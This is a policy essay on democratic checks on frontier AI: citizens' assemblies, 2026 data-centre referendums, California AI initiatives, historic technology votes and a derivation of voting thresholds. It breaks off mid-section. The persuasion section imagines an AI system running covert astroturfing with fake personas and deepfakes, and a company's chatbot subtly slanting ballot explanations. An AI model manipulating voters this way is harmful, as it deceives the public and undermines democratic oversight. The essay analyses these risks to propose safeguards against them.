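Frazier has proposed a People's AI Constitution Council for the United States. It would have 100 randomly selected members, who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would choose three constitutions for AI models from candidates submitted by AI companies, research organisations and the public. A public submission would need 100,000 signatures. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would test how models behave under each constitution and could recall the council if one became outdated.

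The council's power would come from federal purchasing. A company that wanted government contracts would have to offer a model trained on one of the three constitutions, and Frazier expects few companies to give up that business. But a company could legally refuse, or sell the government a compliant model and everyone else a different one. The council would also have no say over how powerful the models become, so a developer could fully meet its standard while training the system that the Statement on Superintelligence seeks to prohibit. Frazier would have experts from government and industry prepare the members' training materials, which would give AI companies some influence over how members first understand the subject.

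Landemore proposes a global plan with three stages. First, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do for them, if anything, and what it should never be allowed to do. The answers would produce a draft constitution for AI within months. People would then correct the draft in online discussions facilitated by AI. Finally, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global citizens' assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the text.

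Participants could propose a limit when asked what AI should never do, but the first stage would mostly reach people who use AI. Landemore admits that the sample might be unrepresentative, but answers that the men who wrote early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations corrected this without discarding the texts. But the people left out of a consultation about AI would include those who avoid the technology, and they are probably more likely than average to want a limit. The companies' models would also summarise the replies. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist which found that the values reflected in the output of 25 leading models were often more extreme than those of average respondents in 88 countries.

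No court could enforce the resulting constitution. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gained influence over decades as governments and campaigners invoked it, though many governments violate it daily. She suggests that countries or companies that refused to take part could lose access to shared safety research or chip supplies. The governments and companies that control the research and the chips would have to agree to impose those penalties, so they would still hold the real authority.

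A global assembly has met before, on climate. In 2021 the organisers of the Global Assembly picked 100 locations at random, weighted by population, and local groups found a member near each one. People from 49 countries deliberated online and presented a declaration at the UN climate conference in Glasgow, which no government had to answer. By March 2025 a successor was being set up, again starting with climate, according to Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*

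In their September 2026 essay, Landemore and Tang argue that a body without enforcement powers might still help to slow AI. They compare the race to a stag hunt, a game theory problem in which hunters can share a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. Every hunter prefers the stag, so a hunter leaves only out of fear that another will leave first. If the United States and China are in this position, they need assurance more than coercion, and that requires a way to verify restraint and a witness both sides believe. Landemore and Tang argue that evaluators hired by AI companies cannot reassure a rival government, but that an assembly independent of companies and states might.

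An assembly could make it embarrassing to defect, but it would need inspectors to find out whether anyone had. The stag hunt analogy also fails if either government would rather win the race than share a slowdown, and an assembly acting as a witness could not change that preference.

### Lafont's objection

The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that assemblies should not have the power to decide for everyone else. Supporters trust an assembly because its members resemble the public but have learned more. However, as members learn, they change their minds, and their conclusions resemble public opinion less. Citizens who did not take part have not followed the same reasoning and cannot vote the members out, so a binding result would require them to defer to it blindly.

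Suppose 63% of the public wants a pause on frontier training, and an assembly of 100 votes against it by 60 to 40. An official tells a supporter of the pause that she would have changed her mind if she had attended. Perhaps she would have, but 40 members still wanted a pause, and she cannot know which group she would have joined.

One reply is that people defer to others all the time. Mark Warren and John Gastil argued in 2015 that citizens can have good reasons to trust such a panel, because its members are ordinary people with no career or campaign donors to protect, and that such trust isn't blind. Such deference works well when an assembly checks facts, such as whether inspectors could detect a hidden data centre. It works less well when the assembly decides how much risk people should accept, because an honest and well-informed panel may have different values from yours.

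Landemore answers in *Open Democracy* (2020) that elected legislatures demand deference too, and that a lottery gives everyone an equal chance to serve. But with about 267 million American adults and 100 seats every two years, someone who stayed eligible for 60 years would have only about a 1 in 90,000 chance of ever joining Frazier's council. Voters can at least remove a senator whose decision they dislike, whereas an assembly has usually disbanded by the time its decision takes effect.

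A referendum answers Lafont's objection more directly because nobody has to defer to the assembly. She supports assemblies that inform the public or expose a gap between the law and considered opinion, and the assemblies in Ireland and Oregon left the decision to voters. Her objection applies more strongly to any plan to let an assembly alone certify the Statement's "strong public buy-in". *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* explains that deliberation reveals only a hypothetical public will. An assembly's approval might show that the public would agree to superintelligence after studying it, but not that the public has agreed.

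In 2004, Bruce Ackerman and Fishkin proposed closing this gap with a Deliberation Day, on which the whole country would meet in small groups a few weeks before a national election. Millions of groups would need moderators, and *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* examines whether an AI-assisted moderator could lead them. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) reports that people were less willing to join a deliberation when they learned that AI would be involved, and that attitudes to AI influenced who stayed away. A national discussion of AI limits with AI moderators might therefore lose many of the people most likely to vote for such limits.

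## Referendums on AI and on earlier technologies

No electorate appears to have voted on whether to limit the training of frontier AI models, but in 2026 Americans voted on dozens of local measures about data centres, which house the computers used to train and run AI models.

### Port Washington and Monterey Park

OpenAI and Oracle are funding a $15 billion data centre campus in Port Washington, a Wisconsin city of about 12,000 people. The city council supported the project by creating a tax incremental district, an area in which a city spends the growth in property tax revenue on infrastructure or incentives for developers. Residents who felt that nobody had consulted them turned to direct legislation, a Wisconsin procedure in which a petition forces a council to adopt an ordinance or put it on the ballot unchanged. Organisers need signatures equal to 15% of the votes cast in the last election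 for governor, according to Urban Milwaukee's *Business Groups Sue to Block Citizen Ordinance Limiting TIF Districts* (2026).

Voters adopted the ordinance on 7 April 2026 by 2,710 votes to 1,371, according to the City of Port Washington's *Certification of the Board of Canvassers* (2026). The city may not create a tax incremental district with a base value or project costs above $10 million, or one that requires a "large capital expenditure", which the ordinance does not define, until a majority of electors has approved it (City of Port Washington, *Notice of Referendum*, 2026). Common Dreams (2026) reported that the ordinance gave residents "veto power over new projects", but a developer who could do without a district would need no vote. The text never mentions data centres, and a large housing scheme might also need a vote. The ordinance came too late for the project that provoked it,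 because the council had already approved that project's $458 million district, as Civic Media's *Did Port Washington voters stop a $458 million data center project* (2026) points out.

Business groups sued, first to keep the ordinance off the ballot and then to overturn it. In October, Judge Adam Gerol ruled that they had shown no actual or threatened injury and that the ordinance did not exceed the council's powers (FOX6 News' *Port Washington data center, judge upholds voter approval ordinance*). The main plaintiff wants higher courts to review the case. The residents' group had to raise thousands of dollars to defend the vote (TMJ4 News' *Residents weigh in after Ozaukee judge dismisses challenge*). For one man who had voted yes, the binding referendum had already served the purpose of an advisory one. He said before the ruling, in TMJ4 News' *Port Washington residents await ruling on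 approved referendum* (2026), that he would not be particularly disappointed if the judge overturned the ordinance, since developers and officials had got the message.

Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, went further in June. An investment firm had proposed a data centre there that would have drawn about 50 megawatts and brought the city about $5 million a year in tax. The firm withdrew the proposal after months of protest, and the council then voted unanimously to put a permanent data centre ban on the ballot. Voters approved it by 10,321 to 1,362, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. The ban is part of the city's General Plan, and only another public vote can reverse it. In that respect it is more binding than anything an AI company has promised, although the state of California could probably still override it.

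### The November measures

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, by the count in National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a rule requiring public hearings before the city approved large industrial projects, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. Other trackers counted more measures but found the same pattern.

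The measures that passed varied more than the results did. Many capped a facility's power demand, typically at 25 megawatts, or paused approvals for a period such as 180 days, and state law often protects projects that already have their permits. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) therefore overstated the outcome when it reported that voters had either banned data centres or halted every planned one. Some places voted for outright bans, including the Ohio cities of Urbana, with 76% in favour, and Hubbard, with 77%. Voters in Piqua, also in Ohio, approved a ban by two to one and recalled three city commissioners who had approved a Meta project, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026). One Kansas measure bans facilities that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day for ten years, and only a public vote can end the ban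 sooner, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

These voters decided whether a company could build in a particular place and on what terms, not what it could train. A developer turned away from Monterey Park can train the same model in another city or country, perhaps a few months later, whereas a frontier training limit would apply wherever the developer went. A local ban also applies to data centres used for other purposes, such as streaming films.

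The voters' reasons were mostly local too. A Florida organiser told Mother Jones that people on the doorstep kept bringing up utility bills and data centres. In Upper Sandusky, Ohio, nearly 77% voted for a ban, but Angela Huffman, who organised opposition there, said she does not oppose AI in general. It would be a mistake to count her neighbours' votes alongside the polls on superintelligence, because people who use a chatbot every day may still not want a power plant next door. Voters who fear extinction may also see no point in moving the servers to the next county.

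Enough local limits could slow training indirectly. The Port Washington campus is designed for 1.3 gigawatts, 52 times the usual 25-megawatt cap. A group called Conserve Ohio wants a 2027 vote on adding such a cap to the state constitution. But a shortage of sites would help companies that already have them. National Law Review notes early market commentary that operating and fully approved data centres are becoming more valuable. The developers closest to superintelligence could then be better protected from competitors without being required to slow down.

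The votes do show that people of both parties will restrict the industry when they expect to bear the costs. In a March poll of Wisconsin voters, 62% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats said the costs of data centres outweighed the benefits. Urban Milwaukee's *Port Washington Passes Referendum On Data Center Deals* (2026) reports that the overall share had risen from 55% in October to 70% in February, the largest shift on any issue in that poll's 14 years. Such a fast shift could also reverse. The pollster, Charles Franklin, put it down partly to the issue being new, before the parties had settled into positions.

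### AI safety on the Californian ballot

Two California efforts came closer to a vote on AI itself. Citizens there can propose a law by collecting signatures equal to 5% of the votes in the last election for governor, currently 546,651, and a simple majority passes it. *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy* (Klaus, Singer and Baldassare, 2025) reports that Californians have filed 2,152 initiatives since 1911. Of these, 401 reached the ballot and 35% of those passed, so about one filing in fifteen has become law.

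In December 2025 Alexander Oldham, who had no political experience, filed an initiative to create a California AI Safety Commission with seven appointed members. Large AI companies would have had to give the commission a safety plan covering job losses and loss of human control, and notify it before expanding a system's capabilities. The commission could have limited the expansion if the plan was inadequate (Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*). Voters would have approved a regulator's power to limit frontier AI development rather than any particular limit.

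The state cleared the proposal for signature gathering on 5 February 2026, and Oldham withdrew it three weeks later. OpenAI had discovered that his stepsister worked at Anthropic and asked California's campaign watchdog to investigate his ties to the industry. According to SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure from OpenAI* (2026), Oldham said that he and his stepsister were not close, that he had written the text alone with help from chatbots, and that he was giving up because of "threats and intimidation from primarily OpenAI". Anthropic denied any involvement and opposed the measure. Oldham admitted that he had only wanted to raise awareness. He would probably have failed anyway, since collecting the signatures typically costs millions of dollars.

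Common Sense Media, a child safety group, had proposed a California initiative with new restrictions on the AI that children can use. In December 2025 OpenAI filed a rival initiative on companion chatbots, which largely repeated a law that Governor Gavin Newsom had just signed. Under both texts, if both passed, only the one with more yes votes would take effect (Jefferson Public Radio, *OpenAI, childrens' advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids*, 2026). A parent who voted for both might have helped the weaker measure cancel the stronger one. This is an easy way to defeat a popular limit, and an AI company could use it against a cap on training.

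In January the two sponsors, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, merged their texts into a single constitutional amendment, which raised the number of signatures needed to 874,641, according to CalMatters (2026). OpenAI promised the campaign at least $10 million. The merged version provided for independent safety audits and banned advertising aimed at children, but left out Common Sense Media's plan to keep minors from using chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk.

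Other child safety groups opposed the initiative. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, joined a coalition that asked OpenAI to withdraw it, arguing that it would limit families' ability to sue and let a company write the rules for its own products. Another critic, quoted by LAist, warned that later changes would need a two-thirds vote of the legislature. That threshold can help keep a legislature friendly to the industry from weakening a strict text, but it protects the industry if the industry helped to write the text.

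California's legislature passed the state's new chatbot rules. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Governor Newsom signed a bill on 10 September that limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires operators to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The bill also makes companies liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against harmful outputs. OpenAI supported the bill after negotiations that *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) describes as sometimes heated. Anthropic, which does not allow users under 18, negotiated an exemption.

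The initiative probably gave those who wanted a law more bargaining power. Its sponsors had said that ideally the legislature would act by itself, and California lets sponsors withdraw a proposal before the election, so they can agree to drop it in exchange for a law. Supporters of a training limit could use the threat of an initiative in the same way. But these deals are private, and the voters whose signatures create the pressure have no say in what the sponsors accept.

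### A national vote that binds nobody

The United States has never held a national referendum. Frazier (2024), in *A National Advisory Referendum on AI*, argues that Congress could hold one on AI by statute, because the Constitution lets it pass laws that are necessary and proper for carrying out its other powers, such as regulating commerce. The result would not bind Congress. People could vote by post or perhaps online, so the states would not need to open every polling station.

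After the First World War, members of Congress debated a national vote on joining the League of Nations. In 1964 Representative Charles Gubser proposed an annual nationwide opinion poll, and in 1980 Richard Gephardt introduced a bill to ask citizens about three issues every two years. Congress adopted none of these plans.

Frazier thinks a formal vote would do more than a poll because AI companies and their critics would have to campaign, which would teach people about AI, and Congress would find the result harder to ignore. He also objects to California setting national policy by default, since its voters may not think like other Americans. These are good reasons for a national vote, but Congress would have to write the questions, and he proposes the vote because Congress cannot decide what it wants. A president who opposed limits could also veto the statute.

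His choice of questions is a bigger weakness for anyone who wants a limit on frontier AI. He would focus on people's work, their data and the long-term well-being of their communities. If 75% of voters told Congress to make AI safety a priority, a senator could cite the result to support either a ban on superintelligence or a voluntary accord. An advisory vote on a drafted bill would be much harder to reinterpret.

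The EU's citizens' initiative is not binding either. The best-known attempt to use it on AI, Reclaim Your Face, called for a ban on biometric mass surveillance and fell far short of the million signatures it needed by its 2022 deadline. Swiss citizens could force a binding vote on a limit on AI training with 100,000 signatures. They appear not to have tried, though they have used the procedure on several earlier technologies.

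### Nuclear power, nuclear weapons and modified crops

| Vote | Question | Result | Legal force | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, November 1978 | Should a law allowing the finished Zwentendorf nuclear plant to operate take effect? | 49.5% yes, 50.5% no | Binding | Parliament banned nuclear power the next month |
| Ten US states and many cities, autumn 1982 | Should the United States and the Soviet Union freeze their nuclear arsenals? | Passed in nine of the ten states | Advisory | The House backed a freeze in 1983, but the Senate did not |
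| Switzerland, November 2005 | Should farming be free of genetically modified plants and animals for five years? | 55.7% yes | Binding | Parliament has extended the moratorium five times, now to the end of 2030 |

Austria's government had already built the Zwentendorf nuclear plant when it asked voters whether to switch it on. The chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, hinted that he might resign if he lost, and some conservatives who liked nuclear power seem to have voted no to get rid of him. The no side won by about 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million. Kreisky stayed and won a larger majority the following year.

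Austrians rejected a law on a single nuclear plant by one percentage point, and their parliament responded with a general ban that it later wrote into the constitution. Few politicians wanted to reopen the question, especially after the Chernobyl accident in 1986. A close vote on AI could also lead to a policy that is difficult to reverse, whether for or against limits. The Austrian case also shows that voters can reject a completed project, even at great expense. This is less reassuring for AI, because a reactor without fuel harms nobody, while thieves can copy a trained model, or its developer can use it internally, before the public votes. A vote on a training run would have to come before the run.

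The freeze campaign's ballot measures asked a very large number of people to support a mutual halt to the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons, and about 60% of those who voted said yes. In California, Proposition 12 passed with 52% of the vote and required the governor to send a letter to the president and other federal officials, which was all a state could legally do about Soviet and American missiles.

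The votes had some effect in Washington. In August 1982 the House of Representatives had preferred a weaker resolution backed by President Reagan, by 204 votes to 202. In May 1983 it passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149. The Senate then rejected the freeze, Reagan kept building weapons, and in 1984 he won 49 states, including all nine that had voted for a freeze. He signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles in 1987, and historians still disagree about how much credit the freeze movement deserves. A state measure that told a governor to ask for an AI treaty would have similar limits. But it would give federal courts less to strike down than a state cap on training would, because asking for a treaty regulates nobody.

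### The Swiss moratorium that kept being extended

The Swiss vote is the closest precedent for an AI pause, because voters themselves imposed a temporary limit on a technology whose risks experts disputed. In 1998 they had rejected, by two to one, a much stricter proposal to ban genetically modified animals and the release of any modified organism. The 2005 initiative kept modified crops and animals out of Swiss farming for five years but left research alone, so pharmaceutical companies had less reason to fight it. The government and parliament still recommended voting no. The initiative won a majority of voters and carried every canton, though it needed only a majority of cantons.

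The government used the time to fund a national research programme of about 30 projects. In 2012 its scientists concluded that growing modified crops posed no greater danger to health or the environment than growing conventional ones. Parliament had already extended the moratorium once, and it did so again in 2012, 2017, 2021 and 2025. Supporters pointed to consumers who did not want the products, farmers who saw little profit in them, and the cost of keeping modified and conventional crops apart.

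By the end of 2030, the five-year moratorium that voters approved will have lasted twenty-five years. It is arguable whether this betrays the vote. An elected parliament passed each extension, and opponents could have forced a referendum on any of them with 50,000 signatures but never did. But voters had not said what evidence would be enough to end the moratorium. When scientists reported that the safety concern looked unfounded, the text did not oblige parliament to act on their finding, and the justification for the moratorium shifted to markets.

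Switzerland's moratorium on new nuclear plants, by contrast, was not renewed. Voters approved it for ten years in 1990, with 54.5% in favour, and on the same day rejected a plan to phase out nuclear power altogether. After it expired in 2000, supporters had to win another public vote to bring it back, and in 2003 they lost with about 42%. With the crops, parliament took the initiative and opponents had to collect the signatures.

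Swiss voters twice accepted a temporary limit after, or at the same time as, rejecting a broader one, so an AI pause would probably also do better at the polls than a permanent ban. But developers would have good reason to doubt that a five-year pause would last only five years. To be credible, the ballot text would have to state who could extend the pause, how often they could do so, and what evidence would end it. An AI pause is also less likely to be extended as quietly as the crop moratorium, which cost most Swiss people almost nothing, because companies with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake would press for an end to a limit on training from the day it began.

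### What a yes or no leaves out

Klaus and colleagues report that many Californians like the initiative process but complain that the measures are too complicated and that they lack the information to choose. Voters in doubt tend to vote no. A training limit would be among the most technical proposals ever put on a ballot, and a voter who wanted some limit could not reject the proposed figure without rejecting the whole measure.

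The data centre measures had this problem on a small scale. Many set their threshold at 25 megawatts because that roughly separates ordinary facilities from the giant campuses people dislike. Critics argued in National Law Review that the threshold lacks a clear technical basis and rests on outdated figures for the size of data centres. Few voters are likely to have had a view on whether 20 or 30 megawatts would have been better.

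Whoever chooses the single option on the ballot can also decide the outcome. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 30% wanted superhuman AI never to be developed, and 34% would allow it once it was shown to be safe and controllable. Suppose all of these people would vote for a ban that could be lifted under set conditions, but half of the second group would rather have no law than a permanent ban. The conditional ban would pass with 64%, and the permanent ban would fail with 47%. A government that disliked both could put only the permanent ban on the ballot and announce that the public had rejected limits on AI.

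Switzerland has a partial remedy. When parliament answers an initiative with its own counter-proposal, voters can approve both and mark which they prefer if both pass. A ballot of this kind could offer both a conditional prohibition and a six-month pause. Supporters of any limit would not have to guess which version was more popular, and a rival text like the one OpenAI filed in California would be less of a threat to the original.

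Neutral wording matters too, and governments can give the job of ensuring it to somebody without a stake in the result. In 2015 the British government planned to ask whether the country should remain a member of the European Union. The Electoral Commission found that a yes-or-no answer might favour remaining, and the government accepted its advice to let people choose between "remain" and "leave". In California the attorney general, a party politician, writes an initiative's official title. The title for Oldham's initiative was "Regulates certain large artificial intelligence (AI) companies", which is neutral, but a hurried voter would have learned almost nothing from it. The summary below it did mention the power to limit new capabilities.

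The most reliable protection is to have voters decide on a finished legal text, as in the Zwentendorf referendum and Swiss constitutional votes. This stops a government from inventing the details afterwards and lets opponents attack a definition before the vote. It does not make the text easier to understand, but citizens' panels can help people judge it, as in Oregon.

### Campaign money

In 2020, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and other companies spent about $200 million on Proposition 22, a California ballot initiative that exempted them from treating their drivers as employees. It passed with nearly 59% of the vote. AI developers could easily afford such a campaign. Some of their investors, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, already back Leading the Future, a political committee that promised to spend at least $100 million on AI-friendly candidates for Congress in 2026.

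The data centre votes suggest that the better-funded side doesn't always win. Technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1 and lost nearly everywhere, according to a campaign group cited by Mother Jones. The group has a stake in the issue, and the votes may not be a fair test of how much money matters. Voters already had opinions about their electricity bills, but they have far less experience to help them judge an advertisement about computation thresholds, and a well-funded no campaign would only need to make them doubtful.

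Political scientists have long suspected that money works better for blocking a proposal than for passing one. In *The Populist Paradox* (1999), Elisabeth Gerber found that business groups in the American states rarely managed to pass new laws through initiatives but were quite good at defeating initiatives they opposed. Proposition 22 shows that a rich enough campaign can also pass an initiative. If Gerber is broadly right, an industry-funded campaign is more likely to defeat a referendum to impose an AI limit than to win one to lift it.

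What people get to vote on also depends on money. Oldham could draft a law for almost nothing but could not realistically pay for half a million signatures, while OpenAI could immediately pledge $10 million to its campaign. A legislature could avoid this problem by referring its own text to voters, as the council did in Monterey Park.

American states cannot ban corporate spending on ballot campaigns, because the Supreme Court ruled in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978) that corporations have a right to it. States can still require campaigns to disclose their donors. Switzerland introduced national disclosure rules only in 2022, and they cover campaigns that spend more than 50,000 francs and donations above 15,000. Disclosure would help voters who use a sponsor's name as a shortcut, which Klaus and colleagues say Californians often do. It is less useful if the sponsor's name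 doesn't show who funds it and its money has passed through other groups, so the rules need to require campaigns to disclose the original source.

### Persuasion by AI

In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman (2026) imagines a referendum in a large European country in 2029. An AI system with secretive funders detects widespread anxiety about the economy and immigration. It drafts an initiative for mass deportations, identifies the people most likely to sign, and fills online forums with supportive posts, written in the local dialect, from invented mothers and retired soldiers. In a fake recording, a political leader endorses the plan. Every formal step follows the law, and the measure wins 58% of the vote. The country then falls into a constitutional crisis.

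The scenario is a useful thought experiment because each step can be checked separately. Drafting is already cheap, as Oldham found, but gathering signatures is not, at least where officials verify that each one belongs to a real voter. An AI system might direct volunteers to more promising streets, but people would still have to sign. The scenario then depends on whether AI can change enough voters' minds.

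The evidence that AI systems can persuade people is now fairly strong. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Donations are a better test of persuasion than survey answers, but they still differ from votes cast after a campaign in which people have heard from both sides.

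Studies on political questions support the same conclusion. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) found large shifts in support for a real ballot measure on legalising psychedelics after Massachusetts residents discussed it with a chatbot. An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 models on about 77,000 people in Britain. Tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference, which counts against the part of David Altman's scenario in which every voter gets a private story. The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and the versions trained to be most persuasive were also less accurate.

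The people in all these experiments had agreed to take part in a conversation, whereas most voters ignore strangers, human or AI, who want to discuss a ballot measure. But plenty of people already ask chatbots about things they don't understand, and in a referendum on training caps, many of them would ask one made by a company the cap would restrict. The company would not need fake mothers or soldiers to influence them. A slight bias in how its model described the drawbacks of a pause could reach millions of people who had asked for an explanation and had no reason to suspect an advertisement.

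This conflict of interest is specific to votes on AI, and rules against fake accounts would not address it. A law could require companies to publish any instructions they give their models about a ballot measure and to let independent researchers test the models' answers throughout the campaign. Researchers could compare models from different companies, but if the whole industry opposed a cap, the models might all be biased the same way, leaving no neutral one for comparison.

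David Altman proposes labels on political content made by AI, penalties for organisations that run fake grassroots campaigns, and a cooling-off period for debate between the day an initiative qualifies and the vote. He concedes that newer models can remove the hidden marks that the labels depend on. The cooling-off period looks more reliable, because it gives fact-checkers and opponents time to respond whatever technology a campaign uses. California already has one in practice, since initiatives for the 2026 ballot had to qualify by 25 June, 131 days before the election. That delay would be acceptable for a limit meant to stop an imminent training run only if an interim limit were in place.

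Governments can also send every voter the same printed account of the measure. Before each national vote, the Swiss authorities post a booklet with the full text and the arguments of both sides. But an official account can be wrong. In 2016 Swiss voters narrowly rejected an initiative on the taxation of married couples after the government told them that about 80,000 working couples paid more tax than unmarried ones. The true number was about 454,000. The Federal Supreme Court annulled the vote in 2019, and the initiative's supporters had lost only time and could start again. If a government's error led voters to approve a dangerous training run, a court ruling three years later would come long after the run had finished.

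## Majorities, supermajorities and turnout rules for imposing or lifting a limit

The share of votes required can decide the outcome of a referendum, as it did in British Columbia, where 57.7% support fell short of a 60% threshold. A threshold above one half favors the status quo. If a cap on frontier training needs 60% and gets 55%, companies can carry on training even though a majority voted for the cap. If the cap were already in force and lifting it took 60%, a 45% minority could keep it in place.

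In November 2026, a supermajority requirement prevented a majority of the Minneapolis city council from restricting data centres. The mayor had vetoed the council's ordinance, and members voted 7–5 to override him but needed nine votes, according to FOX 9's *Minneapolis City Council fails to overturn mayor vetoes on police chief nomination*. A temporary moratorium was due to expire the next day, after which the default would be no regulation. CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override Mayor Frey's vetoes* (2026) reported that one council member warned of "open season".

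Requiring a supermajority for every change favours whichever policy came first, but the thresholds for imposing and lifting a limit can differ. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a country that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling by objecting. The World Trade Organization, which took over in 1995, adopts such rulings unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject them. An AI treaty could likewise require a larger majority to lift a limit than to impose one, or the reverse.

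### The cost of being outvoted

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked what voting threshold a self-interested person would choose before knowing which decisions lay ahead. A higher threshold makes others less likely to impose something harmful on you, and under unanimity you can block anything. But agreement then takes more time and effort, especially near unanimity, where each remaining holdout can demand concessions. The best threshold minimises the total of the expected harm and the effort of reaching agreement. Buchanan and Tullock saw no reason why it should always be one half, and they favoured higher thresholds for decisions that could hurt people badly.

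That seems to support a supermajority for an AI limit, since a limit could seriously harm investors and patients. But blocking a decision can hurt people too. If a neighbour is building something that might explode, a unanimity rule lets the neighbour veto the safety regulations. The political scientist Douglas Rae made this objection in 1975, and it applies directly to frontier training, where people worry about harm from what companies do without a rule.

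Rae argued for simple majority in 1969, and Michael Taylor proved the result the same year. The argument assumes that you don't know which proposals will come up, that everyone is equally likely to vote yes or no, and that you want to be on the winning side as often as possible. With five voters, you get your way about 69% of the time under simple majority. If proposals need unanimity, the figure drops to 53%, because you always win when you vote no but almost never when you vote yes.

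The Rae-Taylor result assumes that losing is equally bad whichever way you voted. That is a reasonable starting point for most legislation, but people disagree about whether it holds for frontier AI, because a person who fears extinction thinks a missing limit is far worse than an unnecessary one.

### A threshold for unequal mistakes

The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter if voters judge independently and each is right more than half the time. Economists have since extended his model to cases where one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. The calculation below treats the vote as evidence about a factual question, whether a limit is needed.

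Let *n* people vote, each independently right with probability *p*. Before the vote, the probability that the limit is needed is π, so the odds are π/(1 − π). Each vote for the limit multiplies those odds by *p*/(1 − *p*), and each vote against divides them by the same amount. If *k* people vote for the limit, the odds become:

[π/(1 − π)] × [*p*/(1 − *p*)]^(2*k* − *n*)

Leaving out a needed limit costs *M*, and imposing an unneeded one costs *F*. The limit is worth imposing when the odds multiplied by *M* are at least *F*. Taking logarithms and solving for *k* gives the threshold:

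*k* ≥ *n*/2 + ln[(1 − π)*F*/(π*M*)] / (2 ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)])

If 101 voters are each right 55% of the time, the prior probability that the limit is needed is 50%, and failing to impose a needed limit does 100 times as much harm as imposing an unnecessary one, the second term is about −11.5. This lowers the threshold from 50.5 to just over 39, so 40 votes are enough to impose the limit. Under the same rule, an existing limit stays as long as at least 40 voters want it, so lifting it takes 62 votes.

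| Probability that the limit is needed | Relative cost of the mistakes | Votes of 101 to impose | Votes of 101 to lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Equal | 51 | 51 |
| 50% | Missing limit 10 times worse | 45 | 57 |
| 50% | Missing limit 100 times worse | 40 | 62 |
| 1% | Missing limit 100 times worse | 51 | 51 |
| 50% | Unnecessary limit 10 times worse | 57 | 45 |

Unlike an ordinary supermajority rule, which protects whatever the default is, this rule protects the limit whether or not it is already in force. It allows many less harmful mistakes to avoid a few more harmful ones. With the 40-vote threshold, the group fails to impose a needed limit less than 0.1% of the time but imposes an unneeded one about 88% of the time. A sceptic who thinks there is only a 1% chance that the limit is needed ends up with a simple majority, even after accepting that failing to impose a needed limit would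 be 100 times worse than imposing an unneeded one.

Few people would let 40 voters impose a permanent law on the other 61, but some institutions let a minority start a process. Four of the nine justices can make the US Supreme Court hear a case, and a third of Denmark's parliament can send most bills to a referendum. Similarly, 40% of a legislature could be allowed to trigger a short pause in frontier training while everyone else examined the evidence.

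### Why a national vote is different

The adjustment of 11.5 votes does not grow with the electorate. Port Washington's referendum on development districts drew 4,081 votes. On the same assumptions, lifting a limit with that turnout would take 2,052 votes, or 50.3%. Among 100 million voters, it would take 12 votes more than half. To justify a 60% threshold in an electorate that size, a missing limit would have to be worse than an unnecessary one by a factor with more than 1.7 million digits. Unequal harms from the two errors are therefore a good reason for an unusual threshold on a small expert committee but a very poor one in a national referendum.

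The model overstates how much evidence a large electorate's vote provides, because it assumes that voters make independent errors. Voters read the same headlines and ask the same few chatbots, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the country consists of 101 equal blocs, each voting together and taking its opinion from a separate source. The calculation then applies to blocs, so lifting the limit requires 62 of them, or about 61% of the vote. With 1,001 blocs, the figure falls to about 51%. With fewer than 23, even a unanimous vote would not be strong enough evidence to lift the limit.

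Correlated errors among voters could justify a 60% threshold, but only if the correlation fell within a certain range, and nobody knows how to measure it well enough to tell whether it does. If the correlation is much higher than that, the vote contains too little information at any threshold. Commissioning separate teams of evaluators to check the same safety claim would probably help more than collecting another ten million votes from people who have all seen the same coverage. If a campaign misled people so badly that most were more likely to be wrong than right, a larger majority would be worse evidence than a smaller one.

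A supermajority might also have a moral justification unrelated to accuracy. Raising the threshold for lifting a limit from 50% to 80% would reduce the largest share of people who could be exposed to danger against their will from almost half to a fifth. The moral case is strongest when the remaining danger is small enough to consider accepting but too large to dismiss.

### Bloomington's ban on superintelligence

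Dave Rollo, a councilmember in Bloomington, Indiana, proposed a much higher threshold than any of these. He had been trying to get his city to act on AI since 2023, when he withdrew a resolution for a moratorium after Indiana University raised concerns (The B Square Bulletin, *Bloomington resolution on hazards of general AI withdrawn*).

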